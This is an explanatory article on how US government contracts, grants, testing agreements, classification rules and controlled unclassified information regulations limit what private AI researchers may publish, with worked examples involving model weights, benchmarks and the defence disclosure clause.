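# Publication controls attached to government funding, contracts and testing agreements for AI research

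## How can a government agreement limit what a private AI researcher publishes?

Publication controls are duties that limit what a person or company may publish under a government contract, grant, research partnership or security clearance. In the United States, a private AI developer can become subject to them by selling software to the military, accepting federal research money, working with a federal laboratory or letting a government institute test an unreleased model. The strictest control is prepublication review, which requires submitting a text to a government body and getting permission before publishing it. Milder controls include giving a sponsor advance notice, or waiting while a partner checks a draft for its own confidential information. Researchers without such ties to the government can usually publish without asking anyone.

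American courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Any such restraint comes with a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and the government had not overcome that presumption. But in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the agency's work in Vietnam without showing it to the agency first. The Court awarded the government his profits, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of that case, that the book held nothing classified.

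The newspapers had promised the government nothing, but Snepp had signed an agreement when he joined the CIA to publish nothing about the agency without prior approval. The Supreme Court stressed that he signed voluntarily and did not claim duress. Once such a promise exists, a judge can set aside the question of whether officials may suppress a particular text, and ask whether the signer broke the promise and whether it was reasonable to require it. The justices added, however, that the CIA could have placed reasonable limits on its employees even without an express agreement. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has criticised the opinion for never discussing the presumption against prior restraints. Courts have not settled how much of the reasoning about an intelligence officer applies to a company that sells AI software, and they sometimes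 strike down a term that makes a government benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right.

### What triggers the duty

Some publication limits apply because the information itself is classified or controlled. Classified information is information that officials have formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The duty to protect either kind still applies after the material is shared. A company that receives a classified briefing on cyberattacks cannot put the contents in a paper, even if its contracts let it publish its own work freely.

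A contract or grant can also require researchers to get approval before publishing, even if the text contains nothing sensitive. The standard disclosure clause for defence contracts, as worded in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), requires a contractor to get written approval before releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, with exceptions for public material and some research. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign and change the contract, gives this approval. Contractors must put a similar clause in their subcontracts, a requirement lawyers call flow-down, so the duty can apply to a small AI firm that has never dealt directly with the Pentagon.

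An AI company may also pool research with a federal laboratory, or sign a testing agreement that gives a government institute access to a model to evaluate it. The company isn't selling the government anything in either case, so the standard procurement clauses don't automatically apply. The signed agreement determines what the company may publish.

The duty can also bind individuals. People who accept access to intelligence secrets commonly sign a personal agreement to submit later writing for review, and the agreement still applies after they change employers. A former intelligence analyst who now works at an AI company may need permission to publish a blog post that a colleague who signed no such agreement could publish freely.

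| Trigger | Who owes the duty | What it covers | Who approves | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Those whom the government has trusted with it | Classified information; CUI | The agency responsible for the information | Prosecution for some classified disclosures; loss of a clearance or contract |
| Contract or grant | The contractor or grantee, plus subcontractors through flow-down | Under the defence clause, unclassified information about the contract or a related programme; under a grant, whatever its terms name | The contracting officer, or the agency that made the grant | Contract remedies; loss of the award or of later work |
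| Cooperative or testing agreement | The company or institution that signed | Joint results, exchanged confidential material or test findings, depending on the text | Whichever party the text names | Remedies in the text; loss of the partnership |
| Person | The individual, even after leaving the job | Writing on the subjects that the secrecy agreement names | The agency that gave access to the secrets | Profits from the publication; a court order to submit future writing |

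Permission to publish under one set of rules does not count as permission under another. When a commenter on the 2013 rule compared the disclosure clause with the manual for classified contracts, the Department of Defense replied that the two sets of requirements were "mutually exclusive", since the clause covers only unclassified information. A contracting officer's approval under the clause therefore does not authorize the release of classified material, nor does it satisfy any personal duty an author owes to an intelligence agency.

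### Contracts, grants and other agreements

Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods, services or research for its own use. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, such as advancing a scientific field, with little involvement from the agency. If the agency is substantially involved, the arrangement is called a cooperative agreement. In a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it does not pay its partner. An other transaction agreement, often used for a prototype, is exempt from most standard procurement rules, so the parties negotiate terms that would be fixed in advance in a procurement contract.

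Whether a researcher signs a grant or a contract can determine whether publication is allowed by default. In the 2013 rulemaking, one commenter wanted the Department of Defense to presume that all the research it funds is publishable unless officials find otherwise. The department said this presumption might suit grants but rejected it for contracts, because contract research might produce "the seed for future defense technologies". If two teams do similar work on image recognition, the one with a grant might be free to publish unless its award terms restrict it, while the one whose contract contains the disclosure clause cannot disclose its results unless it has written approval or qualifies for an exception.

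Other transactions are harder to predict because an agency may negotiate a publication clause as strict as the defence one or leave publication unrestricted. AI developers will probably see more of these agreements. In its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House urged agencies to use them where appropriate for research, prototypes and production, and listed AI among its priority technologies.

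### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

One long-standing policy favours openness. On 21 September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials were worried about Eastern Bloc governments collecting American research, but a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, had found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in the flow of technology to the Soviet Union. The White House also held that American science drew its strength from the free exchange of ideas.

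The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the scientific community. Agencies still use this definition. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for proprietary or national security reasons.

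The White House wanted the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification. An agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, and must then review its awards periodically. An official worried about a line of research therefore has to classify it openly and under the rules for doing so, because the policy prohibits writing a publication veto into an unclassified award.

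The directive makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and by 1985 Congress had already passed relevant laws on exports, atomic energy and other subjects. Academics greeted the directive with relief, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for the administration.

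The directive gives a private AI company only limited protection. It applies only to research that the government funds, and it doesn't make clear whether the "laboratories" it names include corporate AI laboratories. Its definition of fundamental research also depends on what is ordinarily published. A paper on how to interpret a neural network may well qualify, since companies and universities ordinarily publish such work, but the training recipe for a commercial model almost certainly doesn't, because developers guard it as a trade secret. A defence contractor bound by the disclosure clause can't declare its own project fundamental, since that exception requires the contracting officer to make the finding in writing. The directive is also only a president's instruction to agencies, so a later president could withdraw it without going to Congress.

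Later officials reaffirmed the Reagan directive but changed its wording. In a 2008 memorandum, the Department of Defense called classification the "only appropriate mechanism" of control, which is firmer than the original. The department also widened the directive's exception, which had covered only what statutes required, to include anything required by regulation or executive order. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, issued a nearly identical memorandum in 2010, as the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, reported at the time.

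The wider exception matters because the executive branch can write regulations and executive orders by itself. President Obama set up the CUI system by executive order in 2010, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, have since written that CUI "has blurred the lines for fundamental research". People can now dispute whether an agency may control research that is unclassified and, by any ordinary reading, fundamental.

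The first Trump administration kept the 1985 definition of fundamental research. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, on protecting funded research from foreign interference, the White House (2021) wrote that much government-supported research is broadly shared and includes fundamental research as defined in NSDD-189.

In its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese partners. In just over half, those partners had ties to China's defence research and industrial base. The committee attacked the view, which it attributed to some Pentagon officials, that fundamental research should stay open if it is neither controlled nor classified. Even so, its chairman's bill, the SAFE Research Act, targeted collaboration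 and funding. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who work with certain foreign entities. The Association of American Universities, which had opposed the bill, reported that negotiators left it out of the final defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, tightened its rules in January 2026. According to *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, it barred fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies, set up a shared repository of risk reviews and began work on automated vetting. These steps affect who receives funding and how the department vets them, but they don't change the right to publish. In its guidance for screening proposals, the Department of War (2026) still uses the NSDD-189 definition of fundamental research and applies it to work under grants,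 cooperative agreements, contracts and other transactions.

That guidance puts some indirect pressure on publishing, because it gives researchers who hope for Department of War funding a reason to choose co-authors carefully years before they apply. If an applicant's co-author on a journal paper in the past five years belongs to an institution on one of the department's prohibited lists, reviewers must require measures to reduce the risk. The department adds that co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding.

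No policy from 2025 or 2026 appears to have withdrawn or amended the 1985 directive. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House built on the 2021 memorandum and told agencies to roll back over-classification that keeps experts out of national security work. According to AAU, a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law, with provisions on screening, collaboration and high-risk foreign entities.

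If NSDD-189 loses force, the growth of controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the more likely cause. When the government proposed a procurement rule on handling CUI, AAU and four other higher-education groups asked for exclusions covering fundamental research in all fields. They probably asked because they doubted that NSDD-189 protected that research well enough.

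## When does privately produced AI work become classified or controlled information?

The 1985 directive told agencies to classify research if they needed to restrict it, but their power to classify is limited. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations still cited as the governing order in June 2026, information can be classified only if it belongs to the US government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control. If a company pays for its own AI research and does it for its own purposes, the results will usually meet none of these conditions, no matter how dangerous they are.

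Information that passes the ownership test becomes classified only if an official with the authority to classify it decides to do so. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably result from disclosure. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several could cover AI work, including cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of certain systems. But the order's definition of "information" includes the ownership test, so officials can't classify a company's private research merely because its subject falls into one of these categories.

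### What counts as the government's information

An agency that buys a chatbot subscription can use the model but doesn't normally acquire its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A contract could transfer ownership of the weights, but most software sales don't. A licence to run the weights on government computers gives the government a copy, but the company probably still owns the weights.

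If agency employees write the code or design an experiment, the government has clearly produced the results. Work produced *for* the government includes anything an agency commissions, such as a report that a contract requires a company to deliver. The order doesn't define the phrase, and some cases are unclear. For example, a company might discover in its own research that its model can plan an attack on a power grid, and write a memo to warn an agency. The company arguably produced the memo for the government. The agency would have a much weaker case for classifying the company's laboratory notes, because the company didn't run the experiments for the government.

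The order's implementing rules, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, define "control" as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which could cover any company that the government regulates or pressures. Under this definition, an agency that had no part in creating a model would struggle to claim control over it.

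Only government officials can originally classify information, so an AI company can't classify its own findings. Its employees can carry over existing markings when they restate classified material or follow an official classification guide, which the order calls derivative classification. If a contractor or grantee produces something new and believes it needs classification, it has to protect the information and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Publishing in the meantime would breach that duty. Under the order's definition of information, the duty shouldn't extend to research a contractor does privately and apart from its government work. A company whose staff work on both may still find it hard to show which project an idea came from.

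The Obama administration barred officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule would probably protect a paper on why neural networks learn some patterns before others. It gives little protection to a study of how well a model finds software flaws, because that is closer to applied research and officials could easily connect it to national security. Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt that it needs to be classified.

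Authors can't easily enforce these limits. The rule about doubt creates no rights that a court can review. Someone with authorized access to classified information can challenge its status inside the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel, but this procedure excludes documents that authors must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership test. The order leaves the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 in force, and the Act's "Restricted Data" category covers data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, whether or not the government owns or commissioned it. An AI company that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon might therefore create Restricted Data with its own staff and money. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the government to stop a private author from publishing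 such material. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

### Controlled unclassified information

The government can restrict much more material as controlled unclassified information (CUI) than it can classify, because officials don't have to show that disclosure would damage national security. The National Archives' 2016 rules, published in the eCFR as *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (32 CFR Part 2002), treat information with a legal basis for protection as CUI only if the government creates or possesses it, or if someone else does so "for or on behalf of the Government".

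For a private company, most disputes will be about whether it created or possessed the information "for or on behalf of" an agency. The CUI definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, as long as the information didn't come from an agency and nobody created or possessed it for one. An AI developer's training recipes, weights and safety tests are therefore not CUI if the developer made them for itself.

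Under these rules, a company acts "on behalf of" an agency only if it runs a computer system or keeps information in order to process, store or transmit federal information, and this is more than incidental to providing some other product or service. A cloud company that runs an agency's records system would qualify. A company that receives a few agency files while building a chatbot probably wouldn't, but the files can still be CUI because they came from the agency.

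A document can be CUI in an agency's files but not in the files of the company that wrote it. If a company gives an agency a confidential account of how it trained a model, the agency may have to protect its copy as CUI, because federal law restricts the release of trade secrets that companies share with the government. The company can still publish its own copy, because that copy never came from an agency. Not everyone finds this clear, and officials revising a proposed contract rule on CUI in 2026 asked for comments on the status of proprietary information, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment*.

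An official can't designate an AI evaluation as controlled unclassified information (CUI) just because they think it is too dangerous to publish. The information has to fit a category in the CUI Registry, the National Archives' public list of categories and the legal basis for each. An agency head's general power to make decisions or assess risks doesn't count as a legal basis. The requirement is still fairly easy to meet, since a law can be enough if it specifically gives an agency discretion to withhold a kind of information.

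A federal agency must make or approve any CUI designation, but contractors with permission to designate information can apply the markings. A company that wants to further limit who may receive CUI has to ask the designating agency.

CUI is usually CUI Basic, which holders protect under a uniform set of requirements. It is CUI Specified if the underlying law sets its own handling requirements, which can be stricter than the standard ones or just different. An author who wants to share CUI Specified therefore has to read that law as well as Part 2002.

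Part 2002 binds agencies directly but binds companies only through agreements, such as contracts, grants and information-sharing arrangements. If an agency has to share CUI without an agreement, it can only tell recipients that the government strongly encourages them to protect it. An AI company that received an agency's threat summary this way wouldn't breach Part 2002 by publishing it, although another law might still forbid publication. Agencies can't use an agreement to add CUI handling restrictions that the order behind the programme, Part 2002 and the Registry don't permit, but a contract can still contain a separate clause on publication.

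### Markings, distribution statements and release

A CUI document should carry "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" in a banner and name the agency that designated it. For CUI Specified, the banner must also show the category. Agencies may mark individual paragraphs but don't have to, so a researcher with a CUI report might be unable to tell which parts caused the restriction. In a classified document, officials normally have to show which portions are classified.

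Information that qualifies as CUI must be protected even if it isn't marked. But labels from before the CUI programme no longer show that information is protected, and an agency can't restrict a document by stamping it "Draft".

Agencies should share controlled unclassified information (CUI) with people who have a lawful government purpose for it, unless a law or an approved control prevents this. Publication also gives the information to people without such a purpose. An author who wants to publish CUI can ask the designating agency to decontrol it, which means removing the CUI protections. Decontrol can also happen automatically on a date or event that the agency set in advance. But decontrol doesn't authorize public release, so the author may still need approval under the agency's release policy or a contract. Unauthorized disclosure doesn't decontrol CUI or automatically declassify classified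 information.

Defence technical documents often carry a distribution statement as well. This is a lettered notice that limits who may receive the document:

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone; the Pentagon has approved public release |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
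| E | Department of Defense components only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling Pentagon office approves |

Only Distribution Statement A permits publication. An AI contractor who receives a radar data set under Statement C can share it with another government contractor that needs it, but can't put it in a public repository. To publish it, the contractor would have to ask the controlling office to review the data and change the statement. Distribution statements overlap with the CUI category for controlled technical information, which covers technical information with a military or space application that would qualify for Statements B to F. Under Part 2002, agencies must keep distribution statements out of the CUI banner, so a reader has to check both the banner and the distribution statement.

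### Four AI examples

If a company trains a model with investors' money on data it collected itself, neither the classification order nor Part 2002 covers the weights, even after the company sells the finished model to an agency. If the agency installs a copy on a classified network, the agency can protect the prompts, outputs and configuration it creates there. The company can still release its original weights unless another law or the sales contract prevents it. Testing the model in a classified setting can restrict what the company publishes about the test, but it doesn't turn the original weights into government information.

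**Weights fine-tuned on agency data.** Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data. If a contractor fine-tunes a model for an agency, it has produced the new weights for the government, so an official could classify them if they meet the other conditions. The weights may also be restricted because of the agency data used to train them. Under the order, generating classified information "in new form" counts as derivative classification, and under Part 2002, restating CUI in a new document counts as re-use. Language models sometimes memorise and reproduce passages from their training data. If the tuned model can reproduce restricted passages, the agency has a strong argument that the weights contain them.

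The argument is weaker if the model only picked up a general skill, such as sorting maintenance reports by urgency. Neither text mentions model weights, and it is hard to prove that a model has memorised nothing. A cautious contractor would restrict the tuned weights to the same level as the data until the agency decides otherwise, and would keep an untouched copy of the original model. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, which makes it easier to restrict the changes and publish the rest.

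An agency might pay a company to look for weaknesses in an AI system that helps run a military network. The resulting report could be classified, because the company produced it for the government and its subject fits the category for vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. An official could classify it directly, or the company might have to mark it under an existing classification guide. If the report isn't classified, it could still be CUI, because the Registry includes a category for vulnerabilities in information systems.

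Knowledge the company already had is a harder case. Suppose its researchers had found the same weakness a year earlier, in an open-source component and at their own expense. That finding didn't come from the agency and wasn't made for it, so these two systems don't prevent them from publishing it. But they can't mention that the military network uses the component if they learned that from the agency. Dated notes would help the researchers prove what they knew before the contract began.

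Suppose a company and an agency jointly build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure whether models give dangerous help with biology. The agency's staff write 200 questions and the company's staff write 300. The government produced the agency's questions, so it can classify or control them if they meet the other requirements. The status of the company's questions is less certain. They look like private information if the company wrote them for its own use and merely contributed them, but they look like government information if the project plan required the company to write them for the agency.

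Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards and that the items don't reveal separately. For example, five hundred harmless-looking questions might together show which laboratory steps the government considers hardest for an attacker. The company could then have to withhold the full benchmark, even though it could publish many of the questions separately. The partners can avoid some of these problems by recording who wrote each question, and for whom, before they merge the sets.

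### Security certification and the proposed contract rule

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors' computer systems adequately protect sensitive unclassified information. Certification doesn't give anyone permission to publish, and going without it doesn't remove an AI company's duty to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under the contract requirements the Pentagon published in the Federal Register (2025), CMMC applies when a contractor will use its own systems for CUI or other non-public contract information, but awards solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt. A developer selling a standard chatbot might therefore be exempt from requirements that apply to one customising a model with military data.

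The first phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began on 10 November 2025. The second was due to start a year later and would have required outside assessments for contractors handling controlled unclassified information, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Programme managers can still require companies to assess themselves. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

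The DoD CIO's CMMC programme page describes implementation as paused in its first phase and states that companies must still protect information under their contracts. A task force is reviewing the programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the task force had received more than 1,100 responses from industry by September, and that over half of the respondents favoured the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

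Civilian agencies have no equivalent standard CUI clause for all their contracts. The officials who write federal procurement rules proposed one in January 2025 and published a revised version on 23 June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that the rule would extend duties traditionally applied to defence contractors to companies working for civilian agencies. According to the National Law Review, the revised version keeps the main structure of the 2025 proposal and adds a standard notice of CUI requirements. Comments closed on 23 July 2026, when the rule was still a proposal.

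An article in the National Law Review noted that the proposed procurement rule would make agencies list the specific information they designate as controlled unclassified information (CUI). An AI company working for a health agency, for example, would face more paperwork under the rule, but it might learn earlier what it can't publish. Its researchers could use the list to plan a paper that avoids the restricted material, whereas without a list they may discover the restriction only after asking to publish their results.

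### Disputes over excessive marking

Complaints that officials restrict too much information are older than the CUI programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* recounts that Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, a year after the current classification order. The CUI programme was partly a response to agencies that had invented their own labels and applied them inconsistently. Its rules forbid officials to mark information as CUI to hide embarrassing facts, and they count it as misuse to mark information that doesn't qualify.

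Contractors still find the markings unreliable. According to Harper, Davies's office acknowledged in 2026 that companies had complained of "inconsistent" marking and the "operational friction" it caused. Companies wanted agencies to mark documents with more discipline, including paragraph by paragraph, and to publish clear guidance on common types of data. The complaints came from companies that bear the cost of compliance, and Harper's report gives no count of wrongly marked documents, so it's hard to tell how common the problem is. However, the officials accepted that marking was a primary operational challenge for defence suppliers.

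Too little marking also causes problems, because unmarked information can still be CUI. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked that the proposed contract rule include objective signs of what counts as "clear evidence" that information is unmarked or mismarked CUI. Without such signs, a cautious university or company may restrict anything that resembles CUI. The National Law Review described a similar concern that CMMC, the security programme that assesses whole computer systems, could lead firms to over-protect information they have misidentified as CUI.

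An authorized holder who thinks a CUI marking is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if necessary, and the agency must protect the challenger from retaliation. The agency must respond in a "timely" way and give an expected timetable, but Part 2002 sets no fixed deadline. If the holder disagrees with the response, the dispute can go to the National Archives and eventually to the president. The holder should keep obeying the marking while the challenge is pending, so an AI researcher could miss a conference deadline even if the challenge succeeds.

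## What must a defence contractor clear before releasing AI research?

A defence contractor can need the Pentagon's permission to publish a paper even if the paper contains no classified information and no controlled unclassified information (CUI). The usual reason is a contract clause called *Disclosure of Information* (2016). It is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the Pentagon's own rules to the general procurement rules. With three exceptions, the clause forbids a contractor to release unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract" to anyone outside its own organisation.

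### What the clause covers

The prohibition applies whether or not the information is sensitive, and no matter who owns it or paid to produce it. The information only has to pertain to the contract or a related programme, and the clause defines neither "pertaining" nor "related".

Suppose a company adapts its commercial language model to help Navy mechanics diagnose engine faults. The model's accuracy on Navy repair logs and a blog post about what the engineers learned from the project both clearly pertain to the contract. A paper on the original model that the company finished a year earlier probably doesn't. A harder case arises if the engineers notice during the Navy work that the model invents part numbers when a page of the manual is missing, and they reproduce the problem using public car manuals. The clause doesn't settle whether the company can publish this experiment, which contains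 no Navy data but grew out of the contract work. A careful contractor would ask before publishing, or would get the boundary written into the contract before signing.

The clause also restricts more than publication. It covers disclosure to anyone outside the contractor's organisation, including a journal's peer reviewers, a co-author at a university and a prospective investor. Before the Department of Defense issued its 2013 rule on the clause, a commenter asked whether the restriction applied to outsourced computer services. The department replied that contractors should prevent releases by such suppliers, either by passing the clause on to them or by getting nondisclosure agreements. By the same reasoning, an engineer who pastes contract results into another company's chatbot may have released them.

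Not every defence contract contains the clause. Contracting officers must insert it when the contractor will receive or produce unclassified information that might be too sensitive to make public. The department said in 2013 that officers may leave the clause out if they judge that the information can be freely released. A company that plans to publish should therefore raise the matter before it signs. Once the clause is in the contract, it covers all unclassified information about the work, including information that isn't sensitive.

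A company that sells the military a standard product may not have this clause in its contract. The instructions for several neighbouring clauses expressly cover purchases of commercial products and services, but the instruction for this one doesn't mention such purchases. That suggests contracting officers needn't routinely include it when they buy a standard chatbot subscription, though they might still add it to a particular deal.

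The clause has no end date either. One commenter on the draft 2013 rule wanted a permanent Pentagon contact for contractors who need to release information after a contract ends and can't reach the contracting officer. The department replied that these contractors should contact the office that awarded the contract, so it evidently expected them to keep seeking approval.

### The three exceptions

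A contractor can release information if the contracting officer has given prior written approval. A programme manager can't give this approval unless they also hold the contracting officer's authority. AI researchers can easily mistake a programme manager's support for approval, because this technical contact is usually the official they talk to every week.

Information that is "otherwise in the public domain" before the release date is also exempt. A contractor can therefore discuss a published algorithm, but not necessarily reveal that a military system uses it. Because of the word "otherwise", a contractor probably can't leak its own results and then claim this exemption, although the clause doesn't make this explicit.

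The exception for fundamental research matters most to people who write papers, and it has the most conditions. The project must involve no covered defense information, meaning controlled technical and similar unclassified information tied to a contract. The contracting office must have scoped and negotiated the project with the contractor and the research performer. The contracting officer must also have determined in writing that the project is fundamental research under the 1985 openness policy, NSDD-189, and two later Pentagon memoranda.

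Covered defense information can include information that a contractor collects or develops in support of its contract, as well as files the Pentagon provides. Under the definition in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, the contractor's information can be covered if it falls into a controlled category. Technical information can include data sets, source code and executable code. A contractor could therefore create covered defense information by labelling public satellite images to show the weak points of a particular missile defence system.

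The condition applies to the whole project, so one controlled data set can remove the exception for all the other work, including a new training method that has no particular military use. Contractors can reduce this risk by splitting the work into separate projects, such as one that develops the training method on public data and another that applies it to controlled radar recordings. The contracting officer could then decide that the work on the method is fundamental research and leave the radar work under the ordinary rule.

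### Asking for approval

A request must identify the specific information the contractor wants to release, the medium and the purpose. "Results from our computer vision work" would probably be too vague. A usable request would attach the final draft, name the conference and list any code, data or model weights to be released with the paper. The contracting officer's approval of a paper may not cover a code repository that the request left out.

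The contractor must submit the request at least 10 business days before the proposed release. For an academic paper, it is safest to count back from the day the authors send it to the conference, because the reviewers are outside the company. Authors who count back from the day of the talk, or from the day a preprint goes online, could breach the clause by submitting the paper for review months before the talk.

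The clause sets a deadline for requesting approval but not for the contracting officer's reply. If the officer hasn't replied after 10 business days, the contractor still can't publish, because the exception requires written approval. The clause also doesn't list grounds for refusal, require the officer to give reasons or provide an appeal. During negotiations, a contractor can ask for a response deadline or advance approval of a defined set of topics, but the standard text contains neither.

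The flow-down requirement applies at every level, because each subcontract must contain the same instruction to pass the duty on. A three-person AI start-up several layers below the prime contractor, the company that signed with the Pentagon, must send its request through that company rather than directly to the contracting officer. The prime contractor therefore sees the draft, and it may be a competitor. The start-up also has to allow extra time, because the 10 business days count from the request to the contracting officer and the clause sets no deadline for the prime contractor to forward it.

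Several commenters wanted to keep prime contractors out of decisions about whether a subcontractor's work is fundamental research. The Department of Defense refused, saying that the government has no direct contract with subcontractors. It confirmed, however, that when an officer finds part of the work to be fundamental research, that finding also applies to the subcontractors doing that part.

### How the clause changed

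The fundamental research exception dates from 2013. Two years earlier, the department had proposed new wording for the clause as part of a larger rule on protecting unclassified information. Of the 49 respondents who commented on that rule, 14 addressed the changes to this clause. The proposal had a 45-day notice period, and one commenter objected that companies bidding for new work often don't have that long. The department cut the period to 10 business days, citing advances in communication technology since it first adopted the clause.

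The proposal would also have required the Pentagon component responsible for the contract to certify that research was fundamental. The final rule replaced this with a written determination. One commenter argued that the rule conflicted with NSDD-189, which requires agencies to decide on classification before making an award. The department answered that the clause only covers when contractors may release unclassified information, and that other rules govern the timing of classification decisions. This reply does not address the commenter's larger concern. NSDD-189 made classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research, whereas the clause restricts unclassified research until an official finds that it is fundamental.

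The 2013 exception didn't mention covered defense information. On 21 October 2016, the department added the condition that a project involve none, according to the amendment note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). Until then, a contracting officer could have argued that a project was fundamental even if the researchers handled some controlled technical data. The 2016 wording rules this out by making the absence of covered defense information part of the definition of "fundamental research".

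In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting all the procurement rules to keep only what statutes require or sound procurement needs. The Department of War put its rewritten rules on information security into effect on 1 February 2026 through a class deviation, an instruction to contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation. The disclosure clause kept its number, wording and October 2016 date, but the instruction on when to use it moved from section 204.404-70 to section 240.372-3, and some cross-references changed. The clause on cybersecurity assessments, by contrast, got a new number.

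The Department of War's second revision of that deviation (2026), issued in July, kept the disclosure clause's requirements the same. It dealt mainly with a court order about the Chinese company Alibaba and the suspension of the second phase of CMMC, the cybersecurity certification programme. The clause could still change in the overhaul's own second phase. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the department planned to follow the deviations with formal rulemaking, in which the public can comment. In February 2026 Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, asked contractors which rules they wanted changed, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* (2026).

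### Getting a fundamental research determination from DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds much of the Pentagon's more speculative AI research. In its solicitations, DARPA has commonly asked applicants to explain which parts of their proposed work they consider fundamental, while keeping the decision for itself. It may decide that a university subcontractor's work is fundamental and the prime contractor's isn't, or the reverse.

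In April 2026, DARPA announced *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), a programme on communication between AI agents. Suppose a company wanted to develop a general theory of how agents should share information, then test it on a simulated military supply network. If DARPA offered a procurement contract containing the disclosure clause, the company would need a written determination to publish the theory without seeking approval each time.

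The company should start well before it has results. Under DFARS PGI's *Responsibilities of contracting officers*, part of the guidance that accompanies the regulation, the contracting officer makes the determination when the project enters the statement of work, the part of the contract that describes what the contractor will do. That can happen before the award or through a later contract modification. The determination can cover all or a specified part of the contract, and the officer must record it both in the contract and in a separate written finding. In 2013 the department added that the finding should be ready before the researchers begin work.

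In this example, the company would put the theory and the supply network in separate parts of its proposal, explain why researchers ordinarily publish that kind of theory, and state that the theoretical work will use no controlled data. It would then check that the signed contract records the determination. If the researchers later wanted to test the theory on real military logistics data, they should consult the contracting officer first, because using that data could end the exception.

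The Pentagon's 2008 and 2010 memoranda generally treat contract research as fundamental if it is funded from the basic research budget, whether a university or a company does the work. They generally treat applied research as fundamental only if a university does it on campus. An AI company's applied research therefore generally doesn't qualify, even when similar work on a campus would and the company's staff may publish in the same journals.

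A programme's description can't replace the determination. DARPA's June 2026 request for information about its *AI Forge Program* (2026) described the planned work as university-led "fundamental AI research". This is a good sign for researchers who want to publish, but DARPA was only asking universities about their capabilities and hadn't yet agreed any terms with them.

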